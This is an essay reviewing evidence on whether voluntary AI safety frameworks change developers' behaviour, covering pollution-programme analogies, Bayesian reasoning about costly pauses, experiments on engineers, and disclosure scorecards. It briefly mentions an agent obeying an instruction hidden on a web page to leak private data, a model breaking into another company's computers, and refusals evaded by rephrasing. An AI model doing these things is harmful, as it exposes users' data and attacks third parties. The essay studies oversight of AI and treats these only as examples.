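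Harrison's main example is the 33/50 programme. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. Companies that joined got a certificate and some publicity, and faced no penalty if they did nothing. By 1995 releases were 55% below their 1988 level, and the programme became a standard example of voluntary success. Harrison's figures show how much of that success survives a stricter comparison:

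| What the figure includes | Reduction by 1995 |
|---|---|
| All reductions since 1988 | 55% of 1988 releases |
| Reductions after the programme began | 47% of 1990 releases |
| Reductions by participants only | 32% of 1990 releases |
| Participants' reductions beyond the rate that non-participants achieved | 11% of 1990 releases |

For the last row, participants cut their releases by 55% between 1990 and 1995, and non-participants cut theirs by 36%. Participants produced a little under three-fifths of all releases, so their extra 19 percentage points come to about 11% of the total. Even this is probably too high, because larger polluters, who faced the most public pressure anyway, were more likely to join. Two of the chemicals, which account for 27% of the reductions after 1990, also fell under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances.

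Economists still disagree about whether the programme reduced releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had joined. A company got its publicity even if only one of its facilities took part, so this comparison largely removed publicity as a motive. They found no association between a facility's participation and a fall in its releases. Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna also studied individual facilities, but included those whose parent companies had never joined, and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. The estimated effect therefore depends on the comparison group, even for a programme with a numerical target, legally required emissions data and about 1,300 participating companies. The effects of AI frameworks are probably harder to measure, because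 the frameworks have far fewer adopters and much worse data.

Harrison also suggests comparing a voluntary programme with the law that a government might have passed instead. A framework can be better than nothing and still be worse than the law it displaced. Harrison notes that advocates tend to count any improvement as a success for a voluntary programme, while critics of regulation measure regulation against perfect compliance.

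### Five observations, from weakest to strongest

| Observation | At the hiring company | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The company publishes its bias rule | Whether anyone follows the rule |
| Staff followed a procedure | Engineers ran the test before the release meeting | Whether the result affected the release |
| A decision changed at a cost | The head of product postponed the launch and lost a customer | Whether the rule was the reason, and whether the software improved |
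| A measured property of the system changed | The gap in shortlisting rates fell from 20 points to 5 | Whether the test resembles real use, and what caused the change |
| Harm fell | Employers turned away fewer qualified Black women | Whether the framework had anything to do with it |

A published framework is weak evidence of what a company does. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues, who report this case, also warn that a company may do more internally than it publishes. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company falls short of its framework or exceeds it.

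Evidence that staff followed a procedure is better, but easy to over-interpret. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its application are good enough to control the risk. A company could pass the first and fail the second. In an example Harrison describes from the Canadian chemical industry, independent auditors checked that a plant had every part of a management system in place but not how much it polluted.

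A compliance review can also reach the wrong answer. Reviewers want to keep their clients, and a vague commitment is compatible with almost anything the company does. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, or because a record that the company knew of a danger and ignored it could help prove negligence. But Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees performed better when they expected an audit. If that holds for AI companies, reviews could make frameworks more effective as well as check compliance.

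A decision that requires a real sacrifice is more informative, because a company that treats its framework as publicity has little reason to make one. Delaying a launch by a month is little sacrifice if the product was running late or the company was short of computing capacity.

The main danger in measuring a change in the system is measuring the wrong thing. In Canada's public inventory of toxic releases, the weight of releases at reporting sites fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998. When Harrison and a colleague adjusted for the toxicity of each substance, they found a 9% increase. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by counting how often a chatbot refuses requests that mention viruses, if a patient attacker can still get the same help by rephrasing.

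A fall in harm is the ultimate goal, but it is also the hardest result to attribute to a framework because it has the most other possible causes. Among Canadian plants that reported throughout those years, releases fell by 37%. Harrison then excluded the pulp and paper industry, which faced new regulations, and one Quebec factory that had changed its process after enforcement action. Releases from the remaining plants had risen by 7%. This kind of evidence is close to useless for catastrophic harms, because most people would expect a year without an AI-assisted pandemic whether or not the frameworks worked. The most convincing case would therefore combine a costly decision that staff can trace to the rule with an independent measurement showing that the system changed.

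### Signs of an effect and signs of performance

Certain details make it more likely that a rule caused a decision:

- The company wrote the rule before it faced the decision, so it can't have fitted the rule to a choice it had already made.
- The rule says which result should trigger which action, and that result occurred.
- Acting on the rule cost the company money, time or customers.
- Staff cited the rule in messages written at the time, and not only in the announcement afterwards.
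- Competitors with similar systems and no such rule went ahead.

Comparing developers that have frameworks with competitors that don't would be the most useful, but this is hard because most of the leading American developers now have them. Stelling and colleagues name Alibaba and DeepSeek as developers without one, but these are Chinese companies under different laws and commercial pressures, so a difference in their behaviour could have many causes.

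A rule can also work without leaving any of these signs. If engineers know a model will need a certain safeguard, they may build it months ahead, so the company never has to postpone anything. A lack of visible pauses is therefore only weak evidence that a framework is for show.

One sign of performative compliance is a threshold that changes as models approach it. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability, and xAI left them out of the final version, which it published a month after the model. Google DeepMind's framework once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example in its threshold for automated AI research. The next version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". That change makes it harder for outsiders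 to know when a model crosses the threshold, though it doesn't show that one was near it. A company's reason for changing a threshold is much more persuasive if the company published that reason before it had the new model's results.

Testing a system after its release is another sign of performative compliance. The results can't have informed the decision to launch, though they may still lead to a repair.

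Disclosure that grows while outcomes stay flat is also suspicious, for example if a company's safety reports get longer every year but independent testers keep finding the same rate of failures. However, AI systems are becoming more capable, and a steady rate of harm from a much more dangerous model could mean that the safeguards have improved a lot.

### How far one costly pause should move a reader

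Bayes' rule is a way to put numbers on these judgements. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying a reader's initial odds by the Bayes factor gives the odds the reader should hold after seeing the evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's framework constrains its decisions and a 70% chance that it is for show. The developer's new model crosses a capability threshold, and the developer pauses training for a month at considerable expense. Suppose also that a developer whose framework constrains it would pause in 50% of cases where a model crosses a threshold (in the rest, its safeguards might be ready), and one whose framework is for show would pause in 5%. All these numbers are invented.

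Bayes factor = 0.50 / 0.05 = 10

Odds after the pause = (0.30 / 0.70) × 10 ≈ 4.3

Odds of 4.3 to 1 equal a probability of about 81%, so a sceptic who sees a single pause becomes fairly confident that the framework matters.

Suppose that a week before the pause, one of the developer's models broke into another company's computers. Any developer would then have reasons to pause, such as finding the fault, reassuring customers and keeping regulators calm. Say the chance of a pause rises to 80% if the framework constrains the developer and to 40% if it is for show. The Bayes factor is now only 2, so the reader's probability that the framework constrains the developer rises from 30% to just 46%. The pause costs as much as before, but it is much weaker evidence, because a developer with a framework for show is eight times as likely to pause as it was without the break-in.

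| Belief before the pause | After a pause with no incident | After a pause that follows an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 18% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |

These figures assume the break-in was equally likely under both hypotheses. On the same assumptions, if a developer crosses the threshold and carries on, the reader should lower their 30% estimate to 18%, or to about 13% if the developer carries on after an incident.

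The actual pause at OpenAI in August 2026 resembles the harder case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a coming model might reach the "Critical" threshold. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) mentions only the attack.

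More evidence can offset the effect of the incident. For example, investigators might find a memo, dated before the break-in, in which staff recommend the pause because the model is about to cross the threshold. If the chance of finding such a memo is 40% when the framework constrains the developer and 5% when it is for show, the Bayes factor for the memo is 8. Finding it would raise the reader's probability that the framework constrains the developer from 46% to about 87%.

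All of this depends on the probabilities the reader puts in. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much these can matter when a researcher combines many pieces of evidence. In their example, a political scientist has twelve observations about the collapse of a democracy. Eleven are ordinary, of which eight support the political scientist's explanation and three support a rival one. The twelfth, a revealing secret memo, also supports the political scientist's explanation. Counting each ordinary observation as 5 to 1 for the side it supports, and the memo as 50 to 1, gives a Bayes factor of 156,250 in favour of that explanation. A colleague who uses 1.5 to 1 for the ordinary observations and 2 to 1 for the memo gets about 15.

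López and colleagues propose counting the observations that support an explanation and those that support its rival, ignoring how strong each one is. They treat these observations as a sample from everything the researcher might have found, and ask whether more than half of that larger pool would support the explanation. For nine observations against three, their method gives a Bayes factor of about 2.7 under the assumption most favourable to the rival, and about 21 if it treats both sides alike. They would accept the explanation if the first figure were above 1 and the second at least 20, so it passes narrowly.

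Counting observations requires less guesswork, but it assumes they are independent. When a company gives the same reason for a pause in a blog post, an interview and a technical report, those statements are closer to one observation than to three.

### Studies that researchers could carry out

Companies have adopted frameworks at different times, which allows a before-and-after comparison with a control group. Suppose outside testers can get a developer's models to give dangerous help in 20% of attempts before it adopts a framework and in 12% afterwards. Over the same period, the rate at a similar developer without a framework falls from 20% to 15%. The framework's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 3 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both developers would have improved at the same pace without the framework.

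The main obstacle is that there are so few firms to compare. If only one of four similar developers has a framework, there is a one-in-four chance that it will also be the most cautious by luck alone. The Seoul pledge also gave its signatories a common deadline, so many frameworks appeared at nearly the same time. Because companies keep revising their frameworks, a researcher has to decide which version counts as the start. Both xAI and Google DeepMind changed theirs while Stelling and colleagues were assessing the frameworks.

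Researchers could get more cases by looking below the level of the company. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* uses a formal model to suggest several studies of this kind, including a comparison of sectors in which buyers began to require evidence of safety at different times. The paper warns that a sector's underlying risk could distort the result, for example if the most dangerous sectors got requirements first. Researchers could also follow Vidovic and Khanna and compare products within one company that fall under its review procedure with those that do not. But companies send their riskiest products to review, so the reviewed products could look worse even if the reviews help.

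Another test would be possible if a law gave independent researchers the right to examine an AI system from a certain date. They could record whether the developer then started repairing faults faster or hired more safety engineers. The test needs access that is required by law, because a developer that opens its systems voluntarily may do so when it expects good results. Researchers would also need records of repairs and staffing from before the law took effect, which companies usually keep private.

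Outsiders could also repeat the tests that developers report. A company might say its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, for example, while an independent team measures 85%. Researchers could then check whether such gaps are smaller at companies whose frameworks require outside testing. They would need the same version of the model, the same settings and the freedom to publish bad results, and a company can refuse any of these. A small gap would show that the company reports accurately, but not that it acts on the results.

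Finally, defenders and critics of a framework could register predictions before the developer tests its next model. Each side would write down what it expects to happen if the model crosses a threshold, and how likely it thinks a pause would be if the framework were for show. That would stop both sides from reinterpreting the result afterwards, and it would replace the invented numbers in a Bayesian calculation with ones that people had committed to. Registering predictions would take very little effort, but the framework's wording has to be precise enough to predict from. A commitment that the company "may consider" a pause is compatible with either outcome. The company may also keep quiet when a model crosses a threshold, and then outsiders wouldn't know to check the predictions.

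## Experiments and workplace studies on the people who build AI

Companies choose whether to adopt a framework, but in an experiment, researchers can randomly assign which engineers see one. This removes the main difficulty in comparing adopters with non-adopters, because careful engineers are equally likely to be in either group. However, the experiments are small and artificial, and participants usually spend an hour or less on a task. Interviews and workplace observation cover real companies over longer periods but have no comparison group.

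### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text.

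Everyone then answered 11 vignettes, which are short written dilemmas, by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. The researchers based seven on questions that developers had posted on an online forum, about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with a customer, and adapted the other four from an earlier study of business students. One vignette, modelled on a dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car technology, offered a choice between downloading data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home and staying late at work. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code (41 of the 49 who saw it and 47 of the 56 who did not).

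None of the 11 vignettes showed a statistically significant difference for either students or professionals. The result held when the researchers excluded the two students who neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company's background page.

A study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If answers split about evenly, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code moved roughly 27 in every 100 professionals from one answer to the other. After correcting for 11 tests, the shift would have to be larger still. In one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of the others. Even that gap was not significant after the correction, and it may well be due to chance.

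Reading a code briefly is also a weak test of its effect. Both groups had read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific text with a general appeal. It measured what people said they would do when no manager had trained them in the code and no colleague would cite it. One argument for a code is that it gives employees a reason to refuse a boss's unethical instructions, but people answering a questionnaire have no boss instructing them. McNamara and colleagues also cite several experiments in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and some that found no effect.

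The result is evidence against a framework that consists of published principles and a slide in the induction course, but it is much weaker evidence about one that includes reviews, deadlines and someone with the power to stop a launch.

A more striking side result came from a vignette that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking a decision to a notorious case might work better than a code of ethics. But the researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics.

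### Documentation that admits a problem

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested datasheets, which are documents that record how a training dataset was created, what it contains and which uses suit it. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and then to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers also got a sample of 171 photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Boyd deliberately made the sample unbalanced, because a system trained on such data can perform worse for the groups it underrepresents.

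Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, and Boyd did not ask about ethics until late in the interview that followed.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before Boyd asked about ethics | 1 | 3 |
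| After Boyd asked directly | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never raised an issue was the only one who didn't read the datasheet. These numbers are encouraging but small. If datasheets had no effect, the datasheet group would still come out at least this far ahead by chance in about 15% of random assignments.

The engineers' comments as they worked make the effect more believable. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Another joked that much of the document was irrelevant to the task, then read that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs and admitted to "starting to feel uncomfortable".

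However, this datasheet was unusually candid. Boyd wrote it to state that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured may not have consented. A company documenting its own data has reasons to be vaguer, and a vague datasheet could do harm by reassuring its readers. One engineer took the existence of Boyd's datasheet as a sign that someone had probably raised the concerns already.

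Engineers who noticed a problem did not always find a sensible remedy. Two considered darkening the skin in photographs of light-skinned people. One dropped the idea on realising that facial features differ too, while the other started looking for a way to automate it. Many engineers worried about privacy, but only two proposed doing anything about it. All four engineers who considered replacing the data altogether had a datasheet, but an engineer who considered stopping the project did not.

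When Boyd asked directly about ethics, seven of the eight engineers who had not yet raised an issue named one. Asking the question in a meeting takes far less work than writing a datasheet. Boyd thought this could help a great deal, but warned that people who hear the same question at every meeting may learn to answer "no" out of habit.

### Stories for people who think the rules concern someone else

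*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a workplace study of responsible AI (RAI), draws on about 22 hours of observation in 2023 at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates and training modules and was coaching staff to use them. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. Another skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and dealt only with the data sources she needed for her immediate task. One team filled in its assessment templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

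The researchers directly observed decoupling between policy and practice. They studied a single organisation and mostly saw meetings, so they could have missed informal conversations in which staff took the issues more seriously. Still, the governance team was well organised and helpful, so poor templates are unlikely to explain the decoupling.

Nahar and colleagues suspected that staff had heard so much about race and gender bias that they thought responsible AI was irrelevant to products that involved neither. The researchers therefore built a tool that uses a language model to write stories about how a practitioner's own system could cause harm. In one story, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

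The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, they advertised it as a study of how people evaluate machine-learning models in general. Each participant looked for possible harms from their own project, using two sections of Microsoft's impact-assessment template. Everyone did the first section without help. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either plain stories, which the language model wrote from a single prompt, or "sticky" stories, which the tool had reworked to be more concrete, severe and surprising. The two kinds were about the same length.

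| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Both groups had already completed one section and both had stories, so neither practice nor the mere presence of a story can explain the difference. The sticky group was faster on the first section, but the difference on the second remained after the researchers adjusted for that. One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that bias in predicting reoffending had nothing to do with that work. After reading the sticky stories, the same participant conceded that a model could fit English too closely and work badly for other languages.

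Time spent and categories found are imperfect measures, though, because someone can list many kinds of harm without identifying the most likely one. In the researchers' separate assessment of a larger set of stories, a language model rated 89% of the sticky stories as relevant, compared with 98% of the plain ones. Some participants also found the sticky stories far-fetched. Teams that spend time on dramatic but improbable harms may have less time to consider common ones.

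Two months later the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection and checking training data more strictly. One said their team had revised its terms and conditions. None of the three who had read plain stories described a concrete change to their work. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked what they reported.

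Five of the 29 participants were committed advocates of responsible AI, and the type of story made little difference to them. Nahar and colleagues note that people who volunteer to test responsible-AI tools are often advocates too. Earlier studies of checklists and templates may therefore overstate how well these tools work on everyone else.

### Staff who work without authority

An engineer who notices a problem usually has to persuade someone else to spend time or money on it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who were trying to do this. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered outside their official jobs. They most often described companies that acted only under outside pressure, especially from bad press. Some used this by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news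 organisation ProPublica found out about a particular flaw.

Most interviewees also lacked a metric that captured what their work achieved. Someone who prevents a biased product from reaching the public has no figure comparable to a product manager's revenue or user numbers. Volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews. Some interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones, since a team can meet a bad metric and assume the problem is solved.

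The same interviews contain some evidence of real influence. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models headed for release, and the company set up a full-time team only because of their results. This makes it harder to credit the formal structure. A company with a review team may find more problems than its competitors partly because it already employed people who looked for them, and those people may be the reason the team exists.

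Rakova and colleagues sought interviewees who were already involved in responsible AI, partly through recommendations from earlier interviewees, so they heard little from indifferent staff like those Nahar and colleagues observed. They also held the interviews in late 2019, before companies had frontier safety frameworks. A few organisations were already reviewing their systems proactively and spreading the work across several teams, and this may be more common now.

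Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found a similar lack of formal power among AI ethics workers at technology companies. These workers relied on personal influence and charisma in companies that prioritised products and the metrics used to judge them. Raising a concern could carry a high personal risk, because it meant asking colleagues, without official backing, to put those metrics second. Ali and colleagues suggest that the risk may be especially acute for staff from marginalised backgrounds, who are among the people the field says it wants to protect.

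If they are right, a framework's effect depends heavily on who is on the team. Two teams in the same company could follow the same written policy and get very different results because one has a well-connected advocate and the other has a new employee who can't risk annoying anyone. An engineer in Boyd's experiment made the same point: "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

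One remedy is to give these people formal authority. Participants at Rakova and colleagues' workshop recommended the power to veto a project at several levels of an organisation. This fits research on American diversity programmes, where employers that made particular people responsible for results saw the broadest gains. But none of the interview studies compares companies with and without such a veto, so it is only a reasonable guess that a veto would change AI products.

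### Who benefits from a requirement

*Engaged AI Governance* describes a November 2025 workshop at an AI startup with about ten development staff, where developers rated rules that serve users above rules that serve auditors. Simon Jarvers, the study's first author and the company's AI governance officer, gave eight colleagues 90 minutes to discuss 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act. The company's products did not fall into the Act's high-risk categories, so it was preparing for many of these rules by choice.

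Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act's logging rule, for example, suited a team that was tired of relying on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors, and the company installed a tool that both met the rule and recorded errors. Other requirements described what the company already did. An audit confirmed that the product made clear to users when they were dealing with AI, so complying meant documenting this.

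The developers saw the remaining requirements as disconnected from their work. They said technical documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance, and saw formal risk management as a rigid version of the debugging and testing they did every day. The team also did not know whether to start work or wait, because the simplified documentation template that the Act provides for small companies was still unavailable eighteen months after enactment.

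Jarvers and co-author Orestis Papakyriakopoulos trace performative compliance to a question that came up during the workshop about who benefits from a requirement. Developers may see the same documentation rule as a way to understand and improve their system or as a way for outsiders to check up on them, so explaining a rule's purpose might change how carefully staff follow it. One participant wrote afterwards of seeing governance "less like a necessary evil", although seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources.

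This account is plausible, and a developer's opinion of a rule may predict how carefully they will follow it, but it is a poor guide to whether the rule protects the public. The requirements the developers liked were largely the ones that involved the least change. The team already wanted better logging, and the product already told users they were dealing with AI. The rules they resented would have made them do something new. In the formal model of proxy compliance, evidence that outsiders can use also gives a vendor a reason to reduce harm.

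*Engaged AI Governance* accepts that outside oversight needs evidence, and does not propose dropping the unpopular rules. It studied only eight people, at a company that already held two international certifications, and a colleague ran the session. The researchers tracked the resulting work for eight weeks, which is too short to tell whether the new attitudes would last through a busy release schedule.

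### From noticing a problem to changing a release

In both the experiments and the workplace studies, general instructions had little effect on people who saw no connection with their own work. The ACM code did not detectably change developers' answers, and data scientists ignored templates that a diligent governance team had written for them. Engineers paid more attention to a document about the photographs in front of them, or a story about their own product. A company that wants its framework to matter therefore has reason to spend less effort polishing principles and more applying them to particular systems.

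Among staff, the evidence fits well-meant but ineffective effort better than insincerity. Of the 105 professionals McNamara and colleagues surveyed, 100 said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. But these studies mostly cover engineers and ethics workers, so they provide little evidence about the motives of the executives who adopt a framework and approve releases.

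The two kinds of study also examine different obstacles. The experiments focus on attention, testing whether an engineer notices a problem. Many of the people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues had already noticed problems but could not act on them because nobody had given them time, a budget or the right to say no. If managers always launch anyway, a datasheet could double the number of engineers who spot a flaw without changing any product. Conversely, a reviewer with a veto could stop a harmful launch even if the engineers had never read the company's principles.

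None of these studies measures what happened to a finished product. They mostly show whether staff followed a procedure or thought harder about it, which is stronger evidence than a published document but weaker than a fall in harm. The reports of changed decisions come from the participants themselves, and nobody compared the behaviour of a released system with that of a similar one built without the framework.

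Better field evidence is scarce. According to *Engaged AI Governance*, researchers usually interview practitioners about obstacles and seldom test solutions, and few have checked whether governance tools work in real development. Companies protect their internal processes, so outsiders rarely get the access they need. Nahar and colleagues report from earlier research that tools meant to explain a model's behaviour have sometimes left people understanding it less well, and that games that teach ethics can lose their appeal once the novelty wears off.

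A large company could run a much better test itself. It could introduce a new checklist or review to its product teams in random order over a year, which would prevent the riskiest products from all going through the new process first. It could then compare how many launches each group delayed or altered during the rollout. Outside testers who did not know which teams had started could measure the faults in the finished products. Microsoft may well have enough cases for such a test, given how many generative AI products and features it reviews each year.

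## Scorecards of what companies have disclosed

Outsiders can seldom run experiments inside an AI company, but they can read what it publishes. Researchers make a scorecard by breaking a pledge or safety standard into separate questions and scoring each company on its public documents. The scores are easy to compare and quote, but what they measure is less obvious and depends on small decisions about how to score each sentence of a pledge.

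### From a pledge to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the original text.

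One commitment, to protect model weights, included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". A company got the point for this if its public documents showed that only staff who need the weights for their work can access them. Restricting access to code or data did not count.

The researchers collected each company's blog posts, model cards, policies and research papers up to the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to look for more. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them then scored every indicator separately, recording a source and a quotation for each decision. These are some of the results for access to weights:

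| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A service that manages staff access to sensitive resources, including model weights | 1 |
| Microsoft | Strong access controls on its AI technology, with a log of requests | 1 |
| Anthropic | Access-management tools, but no specific statement about weights | 0 |
| Cohere | Limits on who can use cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools | 0 |
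| Apple | Nothing relevant | 0 |

Microsoft's evidence doesn't look much more specific than Anthropic's, and another team might well have scored the two companies alike. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, but they would have agreed on about half by guessing at random. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues published the reason for every score, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

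### How the White House signatories scored

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.3% in the final version, published in the AIES conference proceedings in October 2025. That version's abstract has 54%, but the individual scores total 256 of 480 points, or 53.3%.

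The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The paper again gives a second figure, 22.9%, in its results section. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets all three points, as in the full grid of scores, and 17% if it gets none, as in the text. Some disclosure seems possible without helping an attacker, since at least one company met each of the three indicators, though companies have good reason to say little about their defences against theft.

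All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they also use to market them. Only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, which required tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. Only Google and Inflection showed that they give their trust and safety teams, which handle product abuse, enough resources or authority to act. This fits the interviews in which ethics staff described working without formal power, although a team can have authority that its employer doesn't disclose.

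The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because forum membership was enough to earn two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that circulates information about risks. Those two indicators account for about 5 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

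The first seven signatories also scored higher, at 69%, than the eight that joined two months later, at 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the pledges better. If so, a high score may mostly reflect what a company was already doing. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did within about six months of making a pledge, partly to show whether the pledge changed anything.

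The commitment on watermarking covers audio and images, so a company whose main model produces only text automatically received all four points for it. Cohere's score of 43% would have been 35% if the researchers had left those four indicators out. They made no such allowance for the commitment on model weights, so companies that mostly don't develop models could still score zero on it. The researchers acknowledge that the same pledges fit some signatories poorly and recommend writing different ones for different kinds of company.

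### Frameworks for experimenting and frameworks for accountability

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI first published their scorecard of twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They assessed what each framework commits its company to do, and did not consider model cards, research papers or internal practice. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider".

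In the revised version, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Emirati company G42 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. It is fairer to compare the frameworks with each other, and a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

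That suggests many companies could promise much more without inventing anything. However, promises constrain some companies less than others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company other than the five developers with the most capable models. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may expect that their models won't reach a dangerous threshold soon enough to test the promise.

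Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on finding risks that the company has not already listed, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%. Companies tend to describe research that they hope will produce such measures. This is honest if nobody yet knows what would work, but it gives outsiders little to check.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to experimentation than to accountability. Loose wording and frequent revision are sensible when a framework is used to help a company's own staff work out how to handle unfamiliar risks. But outsiders can hold a company to its commitments only if they can tell when it has broken them. For example, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having outside testers try to defeat its safeguards. The August version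 said only that xAI may give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. Staff at xAI could still learn a lot from working under the August version, but an outsider could hardly ever show that the company had violated it.

A framework might guide real work inside a company and still be nearly useless as a public commitment, which complicates the charge of performative compliance. This weakness matters because companies present their frameworks as commitments, and California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now rely on them as such.

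### Documents for agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with limited supervision, for instance by operating a web browser or editing files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, using public sources up to the end of 2025. Only four of the agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document that describes a system and its safety tests.

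Many of the others run on a model that does have a card, but this may not be enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A model that gives safe answers in a chat window could still follow an instruction hidden on a web page and send someone's private data to a stranger.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 agents, although they refer to a company safety framework for half of the 30. Staufer and colleagues call this "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which companies publish a general framework but little of the evidence needed to judge a particular product.

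Their method handles missing information more carefully than a yes-or-no score does. They write "none found" when they found no information, and "none" only when they confirmed that something was absent. They also gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, so a company that had done good work but not published it had an easy chance to say so. About a quarter responded in some way, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

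### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses much more than pledges in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and harm that systems have already caused. Staff collected public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used this material to assign letter grades. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published only the average of their grades, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

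Anthropic received the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. No company scored above a D+ on plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

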